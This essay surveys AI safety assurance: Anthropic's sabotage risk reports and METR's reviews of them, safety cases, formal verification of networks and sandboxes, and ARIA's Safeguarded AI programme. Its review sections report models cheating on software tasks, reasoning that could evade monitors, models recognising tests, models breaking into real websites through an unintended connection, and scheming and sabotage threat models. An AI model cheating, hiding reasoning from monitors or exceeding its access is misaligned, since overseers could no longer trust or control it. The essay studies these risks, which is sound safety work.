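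Anthropic finished none of these reports before releasing the models to the public. It did publish test results at release, and its rules at the time didn't require a full argument about sabotage for Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic (2026), the company wrote one anyway because it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the level of ability at which the rules would require one.

The pilot report examined nine ways a model might commit sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic made three claims against all of them: Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that a model might not need to write out simple reasoning,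 such as a decision to cheat, so monitors reading the model's reasoning could miss it.

The review also led Anthropic to correct a claim. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without mentioning it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised the report. A reviewer with only a few days might well have accepted the first answer. Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview staff to test what the company had told it, but managed only one interview before publication.

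METR asked more than two dozen questions in three weeks while reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's revisions settled two significant issues and six minor ones, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) still lists two main objections. Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour largely in artificial situations, which the model might have recognised as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that these tests had missed, and it found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than a tenth of its runs on one set of long software tasks.

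The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Two said it already could, and three thought it likely. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

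Anthropic used the survey again in its February risk report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never answered the question directly. The most cautious answer available was also "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so even 16 such answers would have been compatible with anything from no risk to nearly an even chance.

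METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. In March, METR had likewise said it would be less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence is reasonable but available only after release. METR might not have reached the same confidence if it had reviewed either report in time to inform the decision to launch.

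### What carried over to the next model

Anthropic designed the pilot report to apply to later, similar models. METR agreed that the report covered Opus 4.1, so Anthropic could reuse almost the whole argument for a small update.

Larger updates made it harder to rely on evidence from the previous model. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that its goals were unlikely to be dramatically different. After seeing private information about the training, METR thought the changes might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give much assurance about Opus 4.6.

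The outline of the argument has changed little between reports, but the evidence about models' abilities became outdated within months. The Opus 4.6 report kept eight of the pilot's nine routes to sabotage, and the August report has eight very similar ones. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes. Six months later, models had become too good for most of its autonomy tests, so it turned to the survey.

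By August 2026, Anthropic had this problem with its strongest internal model, known as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The remaining measures gave conflicting results. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that Model 2 was only about a month's progress ahead of existing models on one general index, but scored 62.8 per cent on a test of replacing Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8 per cent for an earlier model.

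Anthropic also rebuilt the argument about misalignment, meaning aims or reasoning in the model that its developers would object to. For each kind of misalignment, the August report defines the risk as follows:

*risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop*

The total adds up three kinds of misalignment: misalignment the company already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that it helps much, since nobody can measure the terms. Several of the claims also depend on the assumption that the models aren't good at acting covertly. If that is false, many of the other claims fail too, just as one broken invariant would undermine proofs throughout seL4.

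Mowshowitz is also sceptical that Anthropic would notice a dangerous model. During security tests, its models had broken into real websites over an internet connection they weren't supposed to have, and the company found out only in a later review. Such incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in August, from "very low" to "low". It repeated the new estimate when it released Claude Fable 5.1.

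Mowshowitz found almost all of the August report's 186 pages meaningfully new, which suggests that Anthropic had to do a lot of new work. Some of that work came from improving the method and would have been necessary even if the models hadn't changed.

### Reports on a timetable

Anthropic no longer tries to publish a full risk report with each release. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report every three to six months, describing the situation no more than 30 days before publication. The August report described the situation exactly 30 days before. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

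This sensibly avoids repeating work for minor updates. But at Anthropic's median release interval of 73 days, one or two new models would normally appear between reports. The company itself decides whether each is different enough to need its own analysis. Manufacturers of 510(k) devices make a similar judgement when they change a product.

The policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. METR met that deadline once, for Opus 4.6, when it already knew the argument's structure from the pilot. Outside review is required only if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can also request a review. It had not requested one for the August report by the time the report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor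 chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The rules for these reports change quickly too. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most changes were modest, but in May the company revised its threshold for biological weapons. An aircraft maker can work to one edition of DO-178C for an entire project, whereas a frontier developer may have to judge successive models against different thresholds.

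### A critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the practice. They point out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. If AI safety cases leave out the methods those industries use, that record is no reason to trust them.

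Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI safety cases are written. Much of the AI literature describes a case that a developer writes once a model is ready, to show that tests found nothing too dangerous. In older industries, engineers start the case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because of careful decisions throughout their design, and that passing a flight test can't replace those decisions.

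For a frontier model, engineers would list the hazards before training, estimate each risk, decide what level is acceptable, and choose methods that reduce the risk. They might change the training to limit what the model can do with dangerous biology, or decide against a design whose reasoning people can't read. Managers would have to consider these risks while they could still change the plan.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. In one published sketch, the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results. A safety engineer would expect an intermediate argument for why a model that fails those tests couldn't carry out such an attack.

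They are right about much of the research literature, but somewhat less right about what developers now do. Buhl and colleagues had noted that some industries start a safety case before development, although they used release as their main example. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report also included evidence from training. The company had used an AI to scan its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. METR asked about the results and learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that people had then done a basic check of those.

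Starting earlier could also save calendar time, as it probably did at Sizewell B, because a developer could collect evidence while a model trains. The saving would probably be smaller than at Sizewell B, because nobody can yet calculate how a change in training will affect a model's aims in the way an engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will behave. Much of the evidence would still have to come from testing the finished model.

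### Could companies make a strong case in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated in early 2025 that companies had less than a 20 per cent chance of making what he calls high-assurance safety cases for AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The estimate assumes that companies build and use such AI within four years.

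Such a case would be a thorough, auditable argument that the company's AI has less than a 0.25 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the company's lifetime. Greenblatt chose 0.25 per cent as a rough guess at the risk that people might accept without wanting to delay the technology further.

One obstacle is that the company would have to stop the most capable states from stealing its models, even when those states try their hardest. Greenblatt doubts that any company could do this within four years, especially without crippling its productivity.

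The other is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Greenblatt sees perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the evidence will turn out unusually favourable. Even then, he might put the probability of scheming at about 3 per cent, and the company would have to reduce the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent. Monitoring and restricting the model could help, but Greenblatt sees perhaps a 40 per cent chance that they couldn't provide even a tenfold reduction without overburdening the company.

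AI could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt calculates that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier systems might add about six years' worth of work before the most capable ones arrive. About five of those years would come from systems that make research ten times faster. The company would first need a good argument that those systems weren't sabotaging the work.

These figures are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them would alter the result considerably. Joshua Clymer, another safety researcher, is more hopeful. He thinks a couple of years of careful work could make developers more than 90 or even 95 per cent confident that AI far beyond human ability was safe. They would start with a system they trusted on a limited range of tasks, use it to help build and check a slightly stronger one, and repeat the process.

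Clymer and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to. Clymer doesn't expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction-level risks for at least five years, and 95 per cent confidence leaves a 5 per cent risk, 20 times Greenblatt's limit. Errors could also build up along the chain. If each of ten steps were 99 per cent reliable and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would still be nearly 10 per cent. Clymer is more confident about present dangers such as help with biological weapons, because people can test a company's safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours.

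Greenblatt also predicted that companies would not stop development just because they couldn't make a strong case. Anthropic has since written something similar into its policy. It recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, but it can't commit to following all its recommendations alone, because less careful competitors might then take the lead. It promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. Greenblatt thinks a company that is notably more responsible than its rivals probably shouldn't pause alone, even if it can't make a strong case.

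A weaker case, that the risk is below 5 per cent, would be easier to make, though the company would probably still need the same protection against theft. Greenblatt expects such cases to have little effect on what companies do. He would rather companies analysed the risk and published evidence of danger, partly because of the bias Leveson described in people who have to argue for safety. Feakins and colleagues reply that his criticism describes a badly made safety case, since a good one collects evidence about risks throughout development.

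Anthropic's risk reports give some evidence that weaker safety cases are useful. The reports don't come close to proving a risk below 0.25 per cent, but METR's questions about the pilot report led Anthropic to correct its account of the training. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now thinks they reveal a lot, including alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

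## What could be proved about a frontier model

METR and Mowshowitz could dispute Anthropic's risk estimates because the evidence behind them was partly a matter of judgement. A formal proof would leave less to argue about, but somebody would first have to write down the statement to prove. That statement could concern the ordinary software around a model, the model's own arithmetic, or the model's effects on the world.

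| What the proof is about | Example of a specification | Can anyone write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | a program in the sandbox cannot change files outside it | yes, for many security properties |
| The network as a mathematical function | small changes to this image never change its label | yes, but few such properties say much about safety |
| Effects in the world | the chance that a hospital loses power today is below one in a million | only for narrow systems in well-understood surroundings |

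### The software around the model

A frontier model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which ordinary programs load and run. Other programs confine the model's agents to a sandbox (a closed-off part of a computer), control what the agents can access, and keep each customer's data separate. Engineers know how to specify software like this. seL4's integrity theorem, which rules out changes to data without permission, is close to the guarantee a sandbox needs.

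Like the seL4 proofs, a sandbox proof could cover malicious programs, including a model trying to get out. The developer could release a new model every month without repeating the proof, as long as the sandbox stayed the same.

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), lists the software that runs AI models among its targets. The agency wants proofs that nobody can steal or tamper with weights, prompts or outputs, and that customers who share hardware can't access one another's data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and predicts that AI agents will make it practical for many more components.

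*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how a formal-methods specialist spent five weeks using AI agents, on consumer subscriptions, to build and verify a whole system, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The paper grades each layer's verification separately, and its author doesn't claim that other people would get the same result. Still, like the xv6 proof and Anthropic's work on 123 libraries, the project is evidence that the cost of proofs will soon no longer be the main obstacle for this kind of software.

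Such proofs would still leave a model other ways to escape. The failures ARIA hopes to rule out do not include misconfigured systems, tricked employees, compromised suppliers or physical leaks. It estimates that attacks through code alone account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks. The unintended internet connection in Anthropic's security tests looks like a configuration fault, so a proof about the sandbox's code might not have prevented it.

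A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing actions it has permission to take. An agent that answers customers has to be able to send email, so it could send a fraudulent one. Developers can add formal rules about individual actions, but they often get the rules wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translation from English into formal language usually produces a well-formed rule but often not the intended one. For instance, "Email a customer only after a manager approves" might become a rule that accepts any approval, even one for a different email.

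According to the survey, the most mature approach is to check actions while the agent runs, and it is the only one with a record of use in real products. Its guarantees cover only the next step or the next few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's flight, and the monitor might then block the replacement booking.

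### Bounding a network's output

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula, and a verification tool tries to prove that its output stays within some limit for every input in a given range. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

*a = max(0, x + y)*

*b = max(0, x − y)*

*output = a − b*

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output is never negative. The tool passes the whole range of inputs through the network at once instead of testing them one by one. The sum x + y lies between 0 and 2, so a does too. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so b lies between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

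That bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. It allows a to be 0 while b is 1, which can't happen, because a is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and then b is 0 as well. So the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, the output is (x + y) − (x − y) = 2y. If x is less than y, then b is 0 and the output is x + y. Neither output can be negative, which proves the claim.

Only one unit, b, needed splitting here. If n units need splitting, there can be 2ⁿ cases, which for 50 units is more than a thousand trillion. Good tools find tighter bounds and discard most cases early, but there can still be too many left to check.

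Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition, which in 2025 had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Two long-standing benchmarks in this field show the trade-off between the size of a network and the strength of the property proved about it.

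The smaller one comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version used 45 networks with about 13,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) each. In 2017, researchers proved that most of them have a safety property a pilot would recognise, which is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed.

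VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is among the largest networks in the competition's benchmarks. The property to be proved is much weaker, and requires only that the label of one picture stay the same when some or all of its pixels change slightly. Tools have proved it for only some of the pictures and changes.

Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 75 million times as many as one of the collision-avoidance networks.

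Faster computers alone would not close this gap, because it is unclear which range of inputs to check. A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but changing one word in a prompt can reverse its meaning. Nobody can define a set of prompts that contains every request for help with a weapon and nothing else. Each word a language model writes also becomes part of its input, so loose bounds would get looser with every word.

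In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest of a few numbers. When they better understood how a network worked, they could prove the same guarantee with a shorter proof, but nobody understands a frontier model nearly that well.

AI agents that write proofs quickly would help less with frontier models than with ordinary software. Existing verification tools already run automatically, and they are limited by the number of cases to check and the lack of anything useful to prove. Further training also changes the weights, so each new model would need a new proof.

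### Guaranteed safe AI

An instruction to open a valve may be safe or dangerous depending on what is in the pipe, and no property of the network alone can express that. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) therefore proposes proofs about a system together with its surroundings. A world model describes mathematically how the surroundings behave, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification in that world model, with a numerical guarantee such as an upper limit on the chance of harm.

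For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would include the generators, the power lines and the range of demand on a winter day. The specification might be the hospital limit in the table above, and the verifier would have to prove that the limit holds for every starting condition the world model allows. David Dalrymple, who designed ARIA's programme, contrasts this with testing. He argues in *Safeguarded AI* (2024) that a model's good answers to a finite list of prompts give very little confidence about prompts that aren't on the list.

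The verifier can prove a system safe without tracing every possible future. A ball rolling in a bowl never gains energy, so if it starts with too little to clear the rim, it never leaves, whatever path it takes. Engineers have long looked for quantities like this energy in control systems. For a system controlled by a neural network, an AI can learn such a quantity, called a neural certificate, by trial and error. A small trusted program then checks the certificate, which is far easier than finding it.

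Dalrymple called the whole arrangement a gatekeeper. Frontier models would help people write the world model, search for proofs and train a narrower network that is easier to verify. If the verifier could not confirm that the network's next action was safe, a simpler backup controller with stronger guarantees would take over.

### ARIA's programme changes direction

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple originally aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where full use would be worth billions of pounds.

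The larger hope was that governments and companies would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems like this. Dalrymple thought they might, if making the world safe for unrestricted AI took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's value in the meantime. Developers release new models every two or three months, so 15 years is a very long time to hold the technology back.

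Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes software-tool projects in the programme lasting 27 and 30 months. At its median release interval, OpenAI would release about 15 new models in 27 months. Nine teams were to work on applications, according to University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the specialised team was supposed to develop. ARIA redirected the money to the software tools.

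ARIA then cancelled the next phase of applications in which AI would control physical systems, but let existing projects finish. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had hoped to offer a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available. That assumption had proved wrong. Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

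The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Teams were due to start in September 2026 and work in eight-week cycles. They would spend six weeks building and proving a component, an independent team would attack it for a week, and they would use the last week to review the results and choose a new target.

Theory work also continues, though ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed, including one on verifying neural networks. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But ARIA has funded areas where specifications are easiest to write, and the programme may well end without the gatekeeper demonstration that Dalrymple planned. Funding those areas was probably the right choice for a programme with 19 months left, but it leaves the original idea largely untested.

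### Can anyone model the world closely enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to rules and symbols that people have fully specified, and no one has specified the real world that way. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of rules. Even if they did, proving what an AI will cause tomorrow would require accurate data about the world today, and collecting enough of it would be very difficult.

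Biology is the hardest case, because proving that no molecule designed with an AI's help could make people ill would require a world model that includes the human body. Scientists don't yet know what a large share of human RNA does. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this kind of proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

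Proponents reply that an incomplete world model can still support a proof, provided it makes cautious assumptions. A model of a train, for example, can allow any braking distance from 400 to 900 metres instead of predicting the exact one. A proof that the train always stops in time then holds for every real distance in that range. If ice lengthens the distance to 1,000 metres, the proof no longer applies, so a monitor has to compare the train's behaviour with the model and slow the train when the two differ. Engineers already design safe bridges this way, using approximate rules with a margin for error.

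The reply works for trains and bridges because engineers have learned from long experience which details matter. It works less well for an AI that can act in many different ways, since some of its actions may depend on a detail the formal model left out. A wider margin doesn't always help, because a formal model that allows for almost anything can't rule out harm.

Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions don't make a world model learned from data safe. An error in the model's observations or memory can lead to an unsafe decision and persist after the model is updated. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful and argues for agents that learn a world model and a simpler symbolic version together, so that a verifier can analyse the simpler version and measure how far it departs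 from the original. The paper presents this as a vision, backed by early results.

Some of the checking would have to continue for as long as the system runs. NIST, the US standards agency, takes a similar view of AI security in general. To support monitoring and updating AI systems continuously, it presents a proof that extends Gödel's reasoning to AI (NIST, 2026).

Harm is also hard to define. Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the chance that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Suppose an AI dispatcher diverts an ambulance from a heart patient to a crash, saving two people there, but the patient dies as a result. The patient's death counts as harm, and the two lives saved don't offset it. If such cases were common, the dispatcher would fail the specification even though it saved lives, while one that did nothing would pass.

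A designer could instead weigh lives saved against lives lost, but that is a moral choice that mathematics can't settle. Ammann accepts this, and ARIA has funded research on how the people affected could take part in such choices. Harms such as manipulation or the gradual loss of political power pose a further difficulty because they have no agreed mathematical definition.

### Narrow systems designed by a frontier model

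Proponents can avoid many of these problems by verifying what a frontier model produces instead of the model itself. For example, the model could design a controller for a water-treatment plant and write a proof that the controller never lets the chlorine level exceed a limit. People would still have to judge the world model and the specification, but they wouldn't have to trust the frontier model. Dalrymple looked for applications that suit this approach, where scientists already understand the system, can measure it and can predict its behaviour.

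Anyone could check the proof, so a regulator would depend less on the designer's experts. The regulator would still need to know that the proof covered the installed controller, which Ammann lists as an open problem. Releasing a new frontier model would not invalidate the proof, because the controller would stay the same.

Faster proof-writing would make such systems much cheaper, but people would still have to find out how each plant or supply chain works. One of ARIA's teams interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. AI could help with the interviews and modelling, but it can't make busy experts available sooner. The work would also have to be largely repeated for each domain, since a model of drug deliveries would be of little use for a power grid.

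Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools but doubts that they can replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, because a developer that offered only narrow systems couldn't compete. That seems right for now. Companies sell frontier models as general assistants, and a specification for one would have to identify which answers, to any question, might lead to harm once the user acted on them. Agents that write proofs a hundred times faster would not help developers write that specification. Developers will have to keep relying on tests, monitoring and safety cases for the general assistant itself.

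## How the records compare and whether assurance can keep pace

Another record concerns the general assistants for which nobody can write a specification. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Six outsiders describe their review of it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Their paper is dated 13 months after the model's release, and by then Google had released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reviewers couldn't tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research.

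The table breaks down this case and the earlier ones by the five stages of assurance. Where a record gives one figure for several stages, it appears under the first. A blank means the records give no separate time for that stage.

| Case | Stating the requirement | Producing evidence | Outside review | Repairing faults | Assuring again after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4 person-months | about 4 years, with repairs | | | 2 days to 2 person-years |
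| CompCert | | about 3 person-years, with the code | | | |
| Brazilian flight-control software | 54 months for the first four stages | | | | |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 62 months for the first four stages | | | | 20 months |
| 510(k) devices | | 31 months, with review and repairs (2010 survey) | 75 days | 69 days | |
| PMA devices | | 54 months, with review and repairs (2010 survey) | 171 days | 149 days | 180 FDA days for a significant change (goal) |
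| UK HPR1000 reactor design | | | 61 months, with repairs | | |
| Darlington shutdown software | about 1 year, with evidence | | | | |
| xv6 | 102 days, with evidence and repairs | | | | 2 minutes to 12.2 hours of agent time |
| Anthropic's risk reports | | | 21 to 69 days, with repairs | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case | | | 3 months, part-time | | |

### Which stage took longest

Producing evidence took longest for both kernels, and probably for medical devices too, since formal review makes up only about a fifth of a device's path to market. Much of the 737 MAX's 20-month grounding was spent on repair, because redesigning its two flight-control computers introduced new faults. The records for British reactors don't separate review from repair. ONR mostly blames late or inadequate documents for the delays, so some of the 61 months was spent producing evidence. For frontier models, the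 public records show only how long the review took.

AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to write software proofs and to repair them after small changes. It has helped much less with stating the requirement. Agents can draft a specification, as Paradigm's did for Solidity, but people still have to check whether it describes the right thing. Outside review has hardly changed. FDA review times stayed level after the agency adopted its AI tool, and ONR has used AI to shorten its guides, not to judge safety cases. None of the certification records comes from a project in which agents wrote most of the evidence, so nobody knows yet how much sooner an aircraft or a reactor would get approval if they did.

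### A simple model

Suppose a full assessment takes T days and a developer releases a model every D days. If T is longer than D, each assessment is still running when the next one has to start, and on average T/D of them run at once. An average 510(k) takes 144 days and Anthropic's median release interval is 73, so about two assessments of that length would always be under way. More teams could handle the overlap, as the FDA handles thousands of devices in parallel, but they wouldn't make any single assessment finish sooner. Each result would arrive at about the time the developer released the second model after the one assessed.

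A single team can still keep up if it reuses most of its earlier work. Let f be the fraction of the original work that it has to repeat after a change. The team keeps pace if:

*f × T ≤ D*

For reply capabilities, the small but disruptive change to seL4, f was 0.17. At that rate, a four-year proof would need about 8 months of re-proving (0.17 × 48 months), more than three times Anthropic's release interval. A 102-day proof like the one for xv6 would need about 17 days, roughly a quarter of the interval. A team whose re-proving takes longer than the release interval falls further behind with each release. At about 8 months per release, five releases a year would create about 41 months of work every 12 months.

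The next table gives the largest f that would let one team keep pace with a release every 73 days.

| Work | T | Assessments running at once | Largest f that keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 proof | 4 years | 20 | 5 per cent |
| British reactor assessment, at the new target | 2 years | 10 | 10 per cent |
| 510(k) clearance | 144 days | 2 | 51 per cent |
| xv6 proof | 102 days | 1.4 | 72 per cent |
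| METR's first assessment at Anthropic | 77 days | 1.1 | 95 per cent |

In the records, f ranges from almost 0 to 1. The median xv6 update took 0.03 per cent of the project's agent time, and the longest took 0.6 per cent. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces to seL4 took about 32 per cent of the proof effort up to that point. Clearing the modified 737 MAX took about a third as long as approving the original. A significant change to a PMA device has the same review goal as a new device reviewed without an expert panel, so f for that review is 1.

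Agents could raise f even while they lower T. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it much easier to get agents to write new specifications and proofs than to revise existing ones. Even a fairly simple reorganisation needed careful prompting to keep the agents from returning to the old design.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes constant staffing and calendar time proportional to effort, but neither assumption holds very well. The six reviewers of Google's safety case could have done their four person-months of work in about three weeks if they had worked full-time and divided it evenly. Some work also depends on funding, and the seL4 team has told users that a request for a verified feature outside its own plans must come with enough money to pay for it. Adding people doesn't always help, either. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), outside testers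 often share a single connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limits.

The model also treats review as if it shrank along with the evidence. If E is the time needed to produce the original evidence and R is a review time that doesn't shrink, the condition becomes:

*f × E + R ≤ D*

With E = 102 days and f = 0.17, the evidence takes 17 days. The 30-day review in Anthropic's policy brings the total to 47 days, which is within all three developers' median intervals. A review as long as METR's 69-day review of the pilot sabotage report would bring the total to 86 days, which is longer than the median interval for Anthropic or OpenAI. Once agents have made the proofs fast, the total depends mostly on how long the review takes.

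The weakest step is applying seL4's 17 per cent to a frontier model. Adding reply capabilities changed less than 5 per cent of the kernel's code. The team knew which lines had changed and had a list of about 150 invariants to check. Further training can alter any of a model's weights, and nobody has a list of invariants for its behaviour. A modest update can have a large effect, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Yu similarly argues that researchers have shown that developers can update a learned world model in a structured way, but not that the new version keeps every property of the old one.

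The value of f is therefore probably close to 1 for tests of a model's behaviour, but it may be close to 0 for a proof about the sandbox or a trial that established what a test score means. A safety case contains both kinds of evidence, so a single value of f does not show which part takes the time.

### The case that assurance is too slow

On the most pessimistic reading, the records already show that assurance cannot keep pace with frontier AI. Approval took months on average for medical devices and years for aircraft and reactors, while frontier developers release new models every two or three months. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that certification based on a snapshot taken before deployment poorly suits systems that change afterwards. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

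Dickson urged extreme scepticism that formal verification would soon give strong guarantees against major threats from AI, partly because AI itself would not speed up the work much until too late. Steve Omohundro, who favours provably safe systems, replied that several experts had forecast that AI would reach a human PhD level at theorem proving by 2026. Omohundro expected this to "open the floodgates" for safety applications.

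The forecast about theorem proving was right, as the proofs of xv6 and Fermat's Last Theorem show. But formal verification has surged only for ordinary software, for a reason given in another reply to the post. A programmer can prove that a program never writes past the end of its memory. It is much harder to specify that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. A faster prover doesn't help, because nobody can write that specification without knowing about every such server and every such bug.

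The cases support the pessimists on first approvals of complex products and on anything without a specification. They give less support to the claim that all assurance is slow. A fifth of 510(k) decisions came within 58 days, and the seL4 team re-proved small optimisations in two or three days. Some of the longest delays had little to do with assurance. Westinghouse paused its reactor assessment because it had no customer, and a lack of funding delayed several seL4 proofs.

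Greenblatt puts the chance that companies will make high-assurance safety cases in time at less than 20 per cent, which is the closest thing to a published forecast on this question. The estimate depends mainly on the risks of theft and scheming, so a quicker review process would not change it much.

### The case that the records overstate the delay

Optimists object that first attempts are a poor guide to later ones. Nearly half the effort on seL4 went into tools and other groundwork, while the xv6 project inherited mature tools and used agents to write the proofs. Donaldson, who is cautious about much else, sees growing evidence that language models are good at proof repair. Donaldson thinks that if they can update proofs largely automatically as code changes, formal methods may become practical even for teams that change their software constantly.

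*How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) measured how often proofs survive refactoring, which means rewriting a program without changing what it does. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, those written by AI survived 43 per cent of the rewrites, compared with 11 per cent for the reference proofs. Many of the failures were trivial. Across all the proofs, a fixed edit to a single name repaired 109 of the 139 failures on which the researchers tried it, though this is little evidence about harder repairs.

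*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes a harder case. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use and frees it. The original proof didn't cover data that a program can change after creating it. Such changes can make an old object point to a newer one, which broke the collector's main invariant, much as reply capabilities broke invariants in seL4. People working with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repaired the proof. The paper presents this as human-supervised maintenance, and much of the new development already existed when Codex began.

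The optimists are largely right about software proofs, but their case is weaker for outside review, where experience hasn't reliably saved time. British reactor assessments have not become steadily shorter from one design to the next, and FDA decisions on De Novo requests sped up and then slowed again.

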